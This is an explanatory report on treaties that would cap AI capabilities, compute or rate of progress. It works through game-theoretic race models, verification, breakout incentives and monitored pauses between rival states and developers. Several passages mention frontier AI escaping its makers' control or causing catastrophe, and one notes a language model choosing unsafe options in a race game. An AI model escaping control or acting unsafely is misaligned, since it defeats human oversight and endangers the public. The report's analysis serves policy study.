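# Racing between AI developers under treaties that limit capabilities: compliance, cheating and pressure to loosen the limits

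## What a treaty limiting AI capabilities would restrict, and how competition acts on it

A treaty limiting AI capabilities is an agreement between states that caps how capable AI systems may become, how much computing power may be used to train them, or how fast they may improve. People who propose such a treaty mostly fear that AI systems far beyond human ability would escape their makers' control or help malicious groups build biological weapons. The treaty would restrain the organizations that compete hardest to build these systems, and they would keep competing after governments signed it. A party could comply with the limit, break it in secret, or argue openly for a higher one.

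Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They race when they develop AI faster, or with less care, than they would if their rivals were not doing the same.

The main input to AI capabilities is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a game-theoretic study of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. All three uses draw on the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell by counting the chips in a building whether the owner is using them to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

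### Three kinds of cap

A treaty's cap can be a level of capability that no system may exceed. Under Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, the United States and China stop for some years at the level of top human experts. A cap like this targets the danger directly, but inspectors would struggle to measure capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that rewording a test can significantly change a system's score, and that nobody can list in advance every ability that might do harm. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it, so a company might not learn that a system exceeds the cap until after training it.

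A cap on training compute avoids that difficulty, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed. One chip would need about 32 years to reach the cap, and a thousand chips would need about twelve days. Large training runs therefore require large, expensive and visible clusters of chips, which makes this the easiest kind of cap to police. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, though in many of them crossing the threshold brings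 audits and oversight rather than a ban.

But compute is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at a fixed cap would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore assumes that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development. Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add a ban on some kinds of AI research.

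The remaining option is a cap on the rate of progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended in November 2026 that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Amodei proposed it for domestic legislation, but a treaty could contain the same rule. Deliberately slowing progress without stopping it is called pacing.

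Each of these limits still leaves rivals a way to compete. If capabilities are frozen, they can keep buying chips, which would make a later race faster. A compute cap shifts competition toward algorithms, and a waiting period delays the next step without limiting its size.

### Companies against companies, states against states

Competition between companies and between countries puts pressure on a limit. Bharath Reddy, a technology-policy researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that companies cannot slow down because they compete with each other, and that countries cannot restrain them for the same reason. A company that delays a release or spends heavily on safety may lose users and investors to one that does neither, and a state that holds its industry back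 may lose military and economic ground.

Companies in one country share a government, which can impose the same rule on all of them and punish whoever breaks it. Some companies want their government to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that some forms of coordination among companies are legally challenging and will need government support. States have no such authority above them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, treats the AI race as a case where cooperation is hard because no third party enforces agreements.

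The two levels of competition are also linked, since a government that fears a foreign rival will hesitate to slow its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project is more hopeful about the United States acting alone, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have weaker ones to copy or steal. The group would still let the United States relax its limits if China sped up.

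Only states would sign the treaty, but private companies train most frontier models, so each state would have to bind its companies through law, licensing or inspection. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training runs itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Without the second promise, a government could comply while a company on its territory carried out the forbidden runs. The second promise makes a government responsible for conduct that it does not directly control and may not know about, so it has to inspect its own industry before it can honestly assure a rival that it is complying. Companies also gain a strong interest in how their government interprets the treaty and whether it remains a party.

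### Cheating and loosening

Competition can undo a limit in two ways, cheating and loosening. Cheating means breaking the limit in secret while claiming to comply. Loosening means weakening the limit openly, such as by raising it, adding exceptions, reinterpreting it or withdrawing from the treaty.

The usual reason to cheat is the hope of a breakout, an advance past the cap that wins a lead before rivals can respond. A state can also break out openly, by withdrawing from the treaty and then advancing as fast as it can. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how long the cheater can hide and how much it gains before the others catch up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, reduces this to one quantity, the increase in the first defector's chance of winning the race. The main remedy is verification,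 the inspections, declarations and technical checks by which parties learn whether others comply. Verification deters cheating only if it gives complying parties a long enough response window, the time they have to detect a breakout and answer it before losing their position.

Loosening the limits happens openly, so inspectors have nothing to discover. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The remedies are instead treaty rules on who may change the cap, what evidence they need, and how much notice a party must give before leaving. Finke studies "relaxation conditions," which raise the limit once the parties agree that someone has met them. Finke expects organizations with a financial stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its purpose. The AI Futures Project predicts similar pressure on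 the outside experts who would assess companies' risks.

Loosening the limits can also be the right decision, while cheating on a sound treaty rarely is. If researchers learned how to build more capable systems safely, a fixed cap would deny the parties large benefits for no gain. Finke envisions that an agreement would normally raise its cap in a series of gradual steps. A treaty's designers therefore want to deter all cheating but only some loosening, and they need a way to tell well-founded requests to loosen the limits from self-interested ones.

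Fear of cheating can itself lead to looser limits. A government that suspects a rival of running a secret project but cannot prove it may decide to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of a covert project against the danger of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Better verification would ease that fear, but it would not address demands for a higher cap from companies with products to sell.

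### Three games between two rivals

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can help show when compliance is a rival's best move. Suppose A and B have agreed on a cap, and each chooses whether to respect it or exceed it. The first number in each cell of the tables is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

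In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to exceed the cap while the other respects it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B respects | B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A exceeds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B respects the cap, A gets 4 by exceeding it and 3 by complying. If B exceeds it, A gets 2 by exceeding it and 1 by complying. A therefore exceeds the cap either way, and so does B. The only equilibrium is for both to exceed it, although both would prefer that both comply. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing language models, includes an arms-limit version in which a defense minister is negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. Mutual limits would preserve rough parity, but accelerating while the rival holds back would win a decisive edge.

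In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Under a treaty with this structure, each side's favorite outcome is that both comply.

| Stag hunt | B respects | B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A exceeds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both sides respect the cap and one where both exceed it. A complies if it expects B to comply. But if one side merely suspects the other of racing, it may race too, and then both get 2, which neither wanted.

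In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The worst outcome for both is that neither does.

| Chicken | B respects | B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A exceeds** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In both equilibria, one side exceeds the cap and the other tolerates it. Rivals might face this situation if they believed that a race between them would end in catastrophe but that one side racing alone might avoid it. Each side then gains by convincing the other that it will not stop racing.

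Researchers disagree about which game describes AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on how much weight leaders give to losing control of AI relative to the prize of winning. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome when leaders give loss of control little weight, especially if the rivals are nearly level. More weight can produce a game of trust much like the stag hunt, and still more makes pausing each side's best choice whatever the other does. The model covers the decision to pause in the first place, but a party that has already signed a treaty faces a choice of the same form.

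Verification can also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the numbers in the first table are amounts and B discovers A's cheating with probability *p*, in time to respond in kind, so that both end up with 2. Cheating on a compliant rival is then worth 4 − 2*p* to A on average, which is less than the 3 it gets from complying whenever *p* is above one half. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, though. Gan finds the same pattern in a much more detailed model, where enough monitoring can support cooperation but mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

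None of the three tables includes attempts to loosen the limit. They treat the cap as fixed, so a party can only comply or breach, but a party could also try to get the cap raised before anyone breaches it.

### The position in December 2026

No agreement now in force between states caps AI capabilities, whether by level, compute or rate. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel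 for warnings about dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The dialogue and the channel may build confidence, but they do not limit what either country may develop.

Companies have gone somewhat further on their own. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei recommends. In September, several chief executives signed a White House accord, which *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, describes as mainly self-regulation. Detailed treaty designs exist, some with full draft articles, but no government has adopted one.

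Evidence about how rivals would behave under a cap is therefore indirect. Formal models show what follows from assumed payoffs, and experiments, simulations and war games show how people or AI systems act when the stakes are imaginary. The history of arms control includes real treaties between enemies, but they covered warships, nuclear warheads and biological weapons, none of which improves itself or spreads as easily as software. The conduct of AI companies shows how commercial pressure affects voluntary limits when no treaty partner is watching. The statements and actions of the US and Chinese governments help indicate whether they would accept a cap at all. Treaty designs and critics' objections to them help in judging whether a cap could survive the competition it was meant to restrain.

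## Models of an AI race with no agreement in force

A government deciding whether to keep to a cap has to consider what would happen without one. Researchers have modeled this for more than a decade as a race between rivals with no binding agreement. Some study how much safety the rivals would give up to win. Others study whether a rival would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, which largely determines how much enforcement a cap would need.

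### How a race erodes safety

Many later studies build on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

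A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skipping precautions can help a team. Skipping all of them adds only 1 to its score, which would overturn most leads if capabilities range from 0 to 1.5, but few if they range from 0 to 10.

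The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If two teams have an enmity *e* of 1 and a *µ* of 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), which is 0.75 here, so the winner causes a disaster 25% of the time.

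If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team can take more care because it will probably win anyway. With these numbers, each team in equilibrium sets its safety level at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader has to consider how the team behind it will respond. Suppose A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 0.8. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.6, and B could beat it by choosing a level just under 0.2. B would then cause a disaster about 80% of the time, but at full enmity it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, so that B could only tie even if it took no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided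 by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk of disaster is 52%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
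| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes beating a rival worth more. Extra teams raise it because each has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by gambling, and because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. Knowing where they and their rivals stand also raises the risk, because teams can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes chances, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close.

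Two of these patterns have exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge, as the third row shows. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters enough. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

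Although the model contains no agreement, it can be used to calculate how much teams would gain from one. In the first case, where teams know nothing, each team's expected payoff in the race is 0.375. If both pledged complete safety and kept the pledge, each would get 0.5. A team that then secretly cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9, a violation small enough for an inspector to miss, would raise its payoff only to about 0.51. But its rival would have the same small incentive to cheat, and Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams that keep responding to each other's cuts end up at the dangerous equilibrium.

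### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

Inspections and declarations would show each party to a treaty how far the other had come. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous depends on how much luck the race involves. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same choices and payoffs, for two states, but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.4 wins 60% of the time when *m* is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

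States that learn a rival's capability and discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little fear of being overtaken. If they discover instead that they are nearly level, they cut their precautions sharply only when the race is decisive, meaning that a slight edge almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by taking risks.

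Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was lower. States that did not know even their own capability were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

A race may become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States and Britain could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and American spending on the bomb rose steeply and safety received less attention. If AI follows the same course, disclosure would calm rivals early in the race but alarm them near its end.

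Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare their results with two races between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. American officials could not check, believed they were far behind, and built quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of that buildup. In the space race, however, revealing a capability sped up the competition. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 proved to the American government that a close rival was ahead and led it to hurry its own program. Both cases fit the model, but they are illustrations, and nobody has an independent measure of how decisive either race was.

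In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, because both states carry out dangerous tests before one of them wins. Each state then takes less care, because its rival shares the benefit of its precautions. This version probably fits AI better than the original, since every frontier developer trains and tests powerful systems during the race.

These findings apply only partly to a treaty. In the model, states learn about each other while they are free to race. Under a treaty, a party can also use what it learns to make its own restraint depend on its rival's, a possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to later research. If the treaty collapsed, the danger of disclosure would return, because parties that had inspected each other for years would begin the new race knowing how close they were.

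### How unsafe habits spread

The teams in these models calculate their best strategies, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes only that players copy whoever is doing well. Successful strategies can then spread even if nobody understands why they succeed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues apply this approach to a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Skipping precautions multiplies a developer's speed by *v* but brings a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out the developer's winnings.

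When a large prize is close, it outweighs any profit along the way. If two developers are both safe, each gets a payoff that is scaled to 1. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner but risk a setback, so each gets *v*(1 − *r*) on average, where *r* is the probability of a setback and *v* is each developer's payoff without one. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, worth 2*v*(1 − *r*) on average, and the safe one gets almost nothing.

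Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of a setback. A single unsafe developer among safe ones earns 1.2 while the others earn 1, so others copy it. Eventually everyone is unsafe and earns 0.6, so imitation alone has led them to the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of a setback is 90%, the first unsafe developer earns only 0.3 and nobody copies it.

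In general, developers are better off if all are safe when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but imitation favors safety only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At a speed of 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps between them, where imitation leads developers to take risks that leave them all worse off. Above 0.78, regulation has no effect because developers become safe without it. Below 0.33, regulation does harm because developers gain more from speed than they lose in setbacks. As the number of developers in each race rises above two, regulation helps over a wider range of *r*, until there is no range left where developers become safe voluntarily. This happens because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

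Safe strategies dominate, however, when the prize is far off and developers depend on the profits they earn along the way. The chance that customers or regulators discover unsafe work then matters more than speed. Developers may even be more careful than is best for their joint earnings. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in such cases.

Han and colleagues' advice against regulation depends on measuring welfare as the developers' own average payoff. By that measure, developers working at 1.5 times the speed should accept a 30% chance of a setback. They report similar results for a close prize when a setback also hurts rival developers, but they still do not count harm to anyone else. A treaty cap would exist mainly to protect people outside the race, so it would be justified at much lower levels of risk. The finding about imitation applies better outside the model, since companies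 and states do copy successful rivals.

Other assumptions limit these models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most evolutionary models assume a winner-takes-all race and ignore its social setting. Players also may not behave as the models predict. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time at medium risk and 2% at high risk, but a language model playing the same game showed no such drop.

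### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong's teams and Han's developers always race and choose only how carefully to do so, whereas a cap would require rivals to stop short of the prize. People who think this is hopeless usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" around superintelligence because breakout is too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

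In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that whether two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the payoffs. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the danger this creates.

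Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Suppose also that a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of danger | Both baseline | It alone accelerates | Its rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

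In the first row, a country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, it prefers the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it, as in a stag hunt. The game changes from the first type to the second when *c* passes 2.4, the amount by which a country's expected prize rises if it alone accelerates. That amount grows with the gap between first and second place and with how much accelerating improves the country's chance of winning.

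In this model, both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has already accelerated loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless project added to the danger.

They also let the race run for many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. When *c* = 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1.4 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, two countries committed to fixed strategies can sustain the baseline pace if it earns each of them about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn each of them 1.4 more. The baseline pace seems unlikely to be more profitable before AGI arrives, since faster development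 usually gives companies better products to sell.

Threats are a more plausible way to sustain restraint. Each country can promise to keep the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. If AGI is distant enough, the threat works as long as joint restraint leaves both better off than joint acceleration. Each country must be able to notice when the other speeds up. The threat also weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains for punishment, so a cap that relied on it would be least stable when the parties needed it most.

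### How bad catastrophe would have to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the fixed cost with a probability *p* that the winner loses control of its system. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it safely gains *W* and its rival loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both sides lose *D*. Building alone then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is worse than a mutual pause whenever *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it.

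If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the essay concludes that, by such leaders' own estimates, the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence.

That conclusion also depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which nobody has measured for any leader. Readers of the essay objected that a person who expects superintelligence to prevent aging or to shape the whole future might value winning as highly as they fear catastrophe. The ratio also varies with who is deciding, since a company's chief executive may gain much more from winning than a head of government would, and may give less weight to deaths among strangers.

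The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a side does when its rival pauses, and that harm matters only when the rival builds. But it does affect how sure a side must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. Suppose a government thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and puts its probability at 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the government should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be 71% sure. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore make an agreement fail even in a stag hunt.

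Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments would need very little trust in each other to refrain from racing. They start from the premise of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A government that saw its rival nearing success would then have reason to attack the rival's data centers before it finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because such a project would be very hard to hide. A system able to defeat a superpower would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, and if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country. They conclude that each government should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone.

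They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but their argument requires this order.) Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than one-in-nine likely to comply. On this view, verification could be far from perfect, and a treaty would hardly need enforcement.

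The payoff of 2 for racing alone is the model's weak point, because a decisive military advantage would make sole possession of superintelligence tempting. If that payoff were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman do not claim to have estimated these numbers, and one of their examples shows how a cautious government could still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will build it. An agreement would have to lower the 20% estimate, which would require China to convince them that it was holding back.

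### What changes when one side is ahead

These three models give both sides the same payoffs, but real rivals are rarely evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues, who show how leaders' fear of losing control can turn a race into a game of trust, also model a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Luck plays much the same role as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

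If two rivals are evenly matched, each gets nothing if the other wins, and luck plays little part in the race, then by the formulas racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the rivals play a game of trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then brings a less clear advantage. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

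The game is no longer one of trust if one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The frontrunner expects to win without taking risks, while the laggard's only real chance is to overtake a careful rival. At a *C* of 3, evenly matched states could sustain a pause if they trusted each other, but this laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner would pause.

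In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

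The moratorium model has two limits when applied to a treaty. First, a state that "pauses" in the model still develops superintelligence, but with full precautions, so a mutual pause ends in a safe victory for one side. A cap that kept both sides from building superintelligence would rule out that victory, and states might have to fear catastrophe more to accept it. Second, nobody knows what value leaders give to *C*. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that it is rising. These suggest growing concern, but they cannot show whether a particular president would set *C* at 1 or at 9.

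### What each game would require of a cap

The models differ mainly in the numbers their creators put into them, and less in their logic. The rivals move closer to a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is larger, when sprinting gives a greater advantage, or when catastrophe is less likely or less severe. The essay adds another game, Deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than pause together. It arises when catastrophe seems very unlikely and a side would gain more by winning the race than it would lose by being beaten.

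| Game | Beliefs that produce it | What a cap would need |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Catastrophe is very unlikely and losing is tolerable | A reason to exist, since neither party would want it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The prize outweighs the danger | Detection and penalties that cancel the gain from a breach |
| Stag hunt | The danger outweighs the prize | Evidence that the rival is complying |
| Subversion | The danger is serious but one side is well ahead | Penalties or compensation directed at the laggard |
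| Voluntary restraint | The danger is so great that racing never pays | Little beyond a shared understanding of the danger |

A treaty would change the payoffs through inspections, penalties and the time each side has to respond. These one-shot games leave out all three, but Gan's model of a monitored pause includes some of them.

The rivals may also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Under the essay's payoffs, where catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 20% would pause if its rival did. A rival that puts the risk at 5% would build in any case, and the worried government, expecting this, would build too. One skeptical government is therefore enough to bring the race back. A treaty between the two would need penalties to stop the skeptical government from building, though the worried one would comply without them if its rival did. The skeptical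 government would also have reason to exaggerate its concern, because the worried government would pause if it expected its rival to do the same.

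## When cheating on a limit pays: detection, response time and the cost of monitoring

A party that keeps to a cap gives up the chance to pull ahead and must hope its rival does the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on inspection methods that draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that states may refuse to restrain themselves on those terms, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Inspections solve this problem only if they lead each party to expect that it would lose more than it gained by cheating.

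### When a breach is worth the risk

A party considering a secret breakout can compare three payoffs. It gets *C* if both sides keep to the cap and *T* if its breakout succeeds before the rival can respond. If the rival finds out in time, the two return to an open race, which is worth *R*. If *q* is the chance of escaping detection for long enough, cheating pays *qT* + (1 − *q*)*R* on average. The party complies when this is no more than *C*, or equivalently when

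*q*(*T* − *R*) ≤ *C* − *R*.

The left side is the gain from a successful breakout, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. The right side is the value of continued cooperation. Both are measured relative to an open race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, *T* is 4, *C* is 3 and *R* is 2, so cheating no longer brings a net gain once *q* falls to one half.

If *T* is below *C*, as Katzke and Futerman believe it is for superintelligence, a party would not cheat even if it were certain to succeed. Deterrence matters for rivals who would still prefer to win alone.

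Rivals who deal with each other year after year can also threaten to race forever after any breach, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Suppose each side values next year's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Even if a cheater always got away with it for the first year, both sides would comply as long as

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, *δ* has to be at least one half, so even fairly impatient governments would comply.

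The formula assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater next year. If a breakout instead has a 25% chance of winning a permanent lead, worth 4 to the cheater every year from then on, *δ* has to be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. If the chance is 50% or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheater gains immediately and expects to do at least as well in later years as it would by complying. Some models of military rivalry include moves this drastic. In *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023), states can invest in a technology to eliminate their rival. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), states choose whether to attack as well as how much to arm, and they can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows.

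Superintelligence might give its first owner a permanent lead, which would make the threat of later punishment a weaker deterrent. A treaty that capped AI below that level would therefore depend more than most agreements do on catching violators before they built superintelligence.

### A monitored pause between a leader and a follower

Gan models how much time a complying country would have to catch a breakout, and how much monitoring the two sides would be willing to pay for. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. The pause begins when the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field.

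If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, if diffusion initially contributes *u* times as much as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lag, or about twice the lag when *u* is 4.

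Both countries gain from a mutual pause because they learn more about safety before going further. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race and 7% after a 24-month pause, assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's less careful program also runs to completion, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

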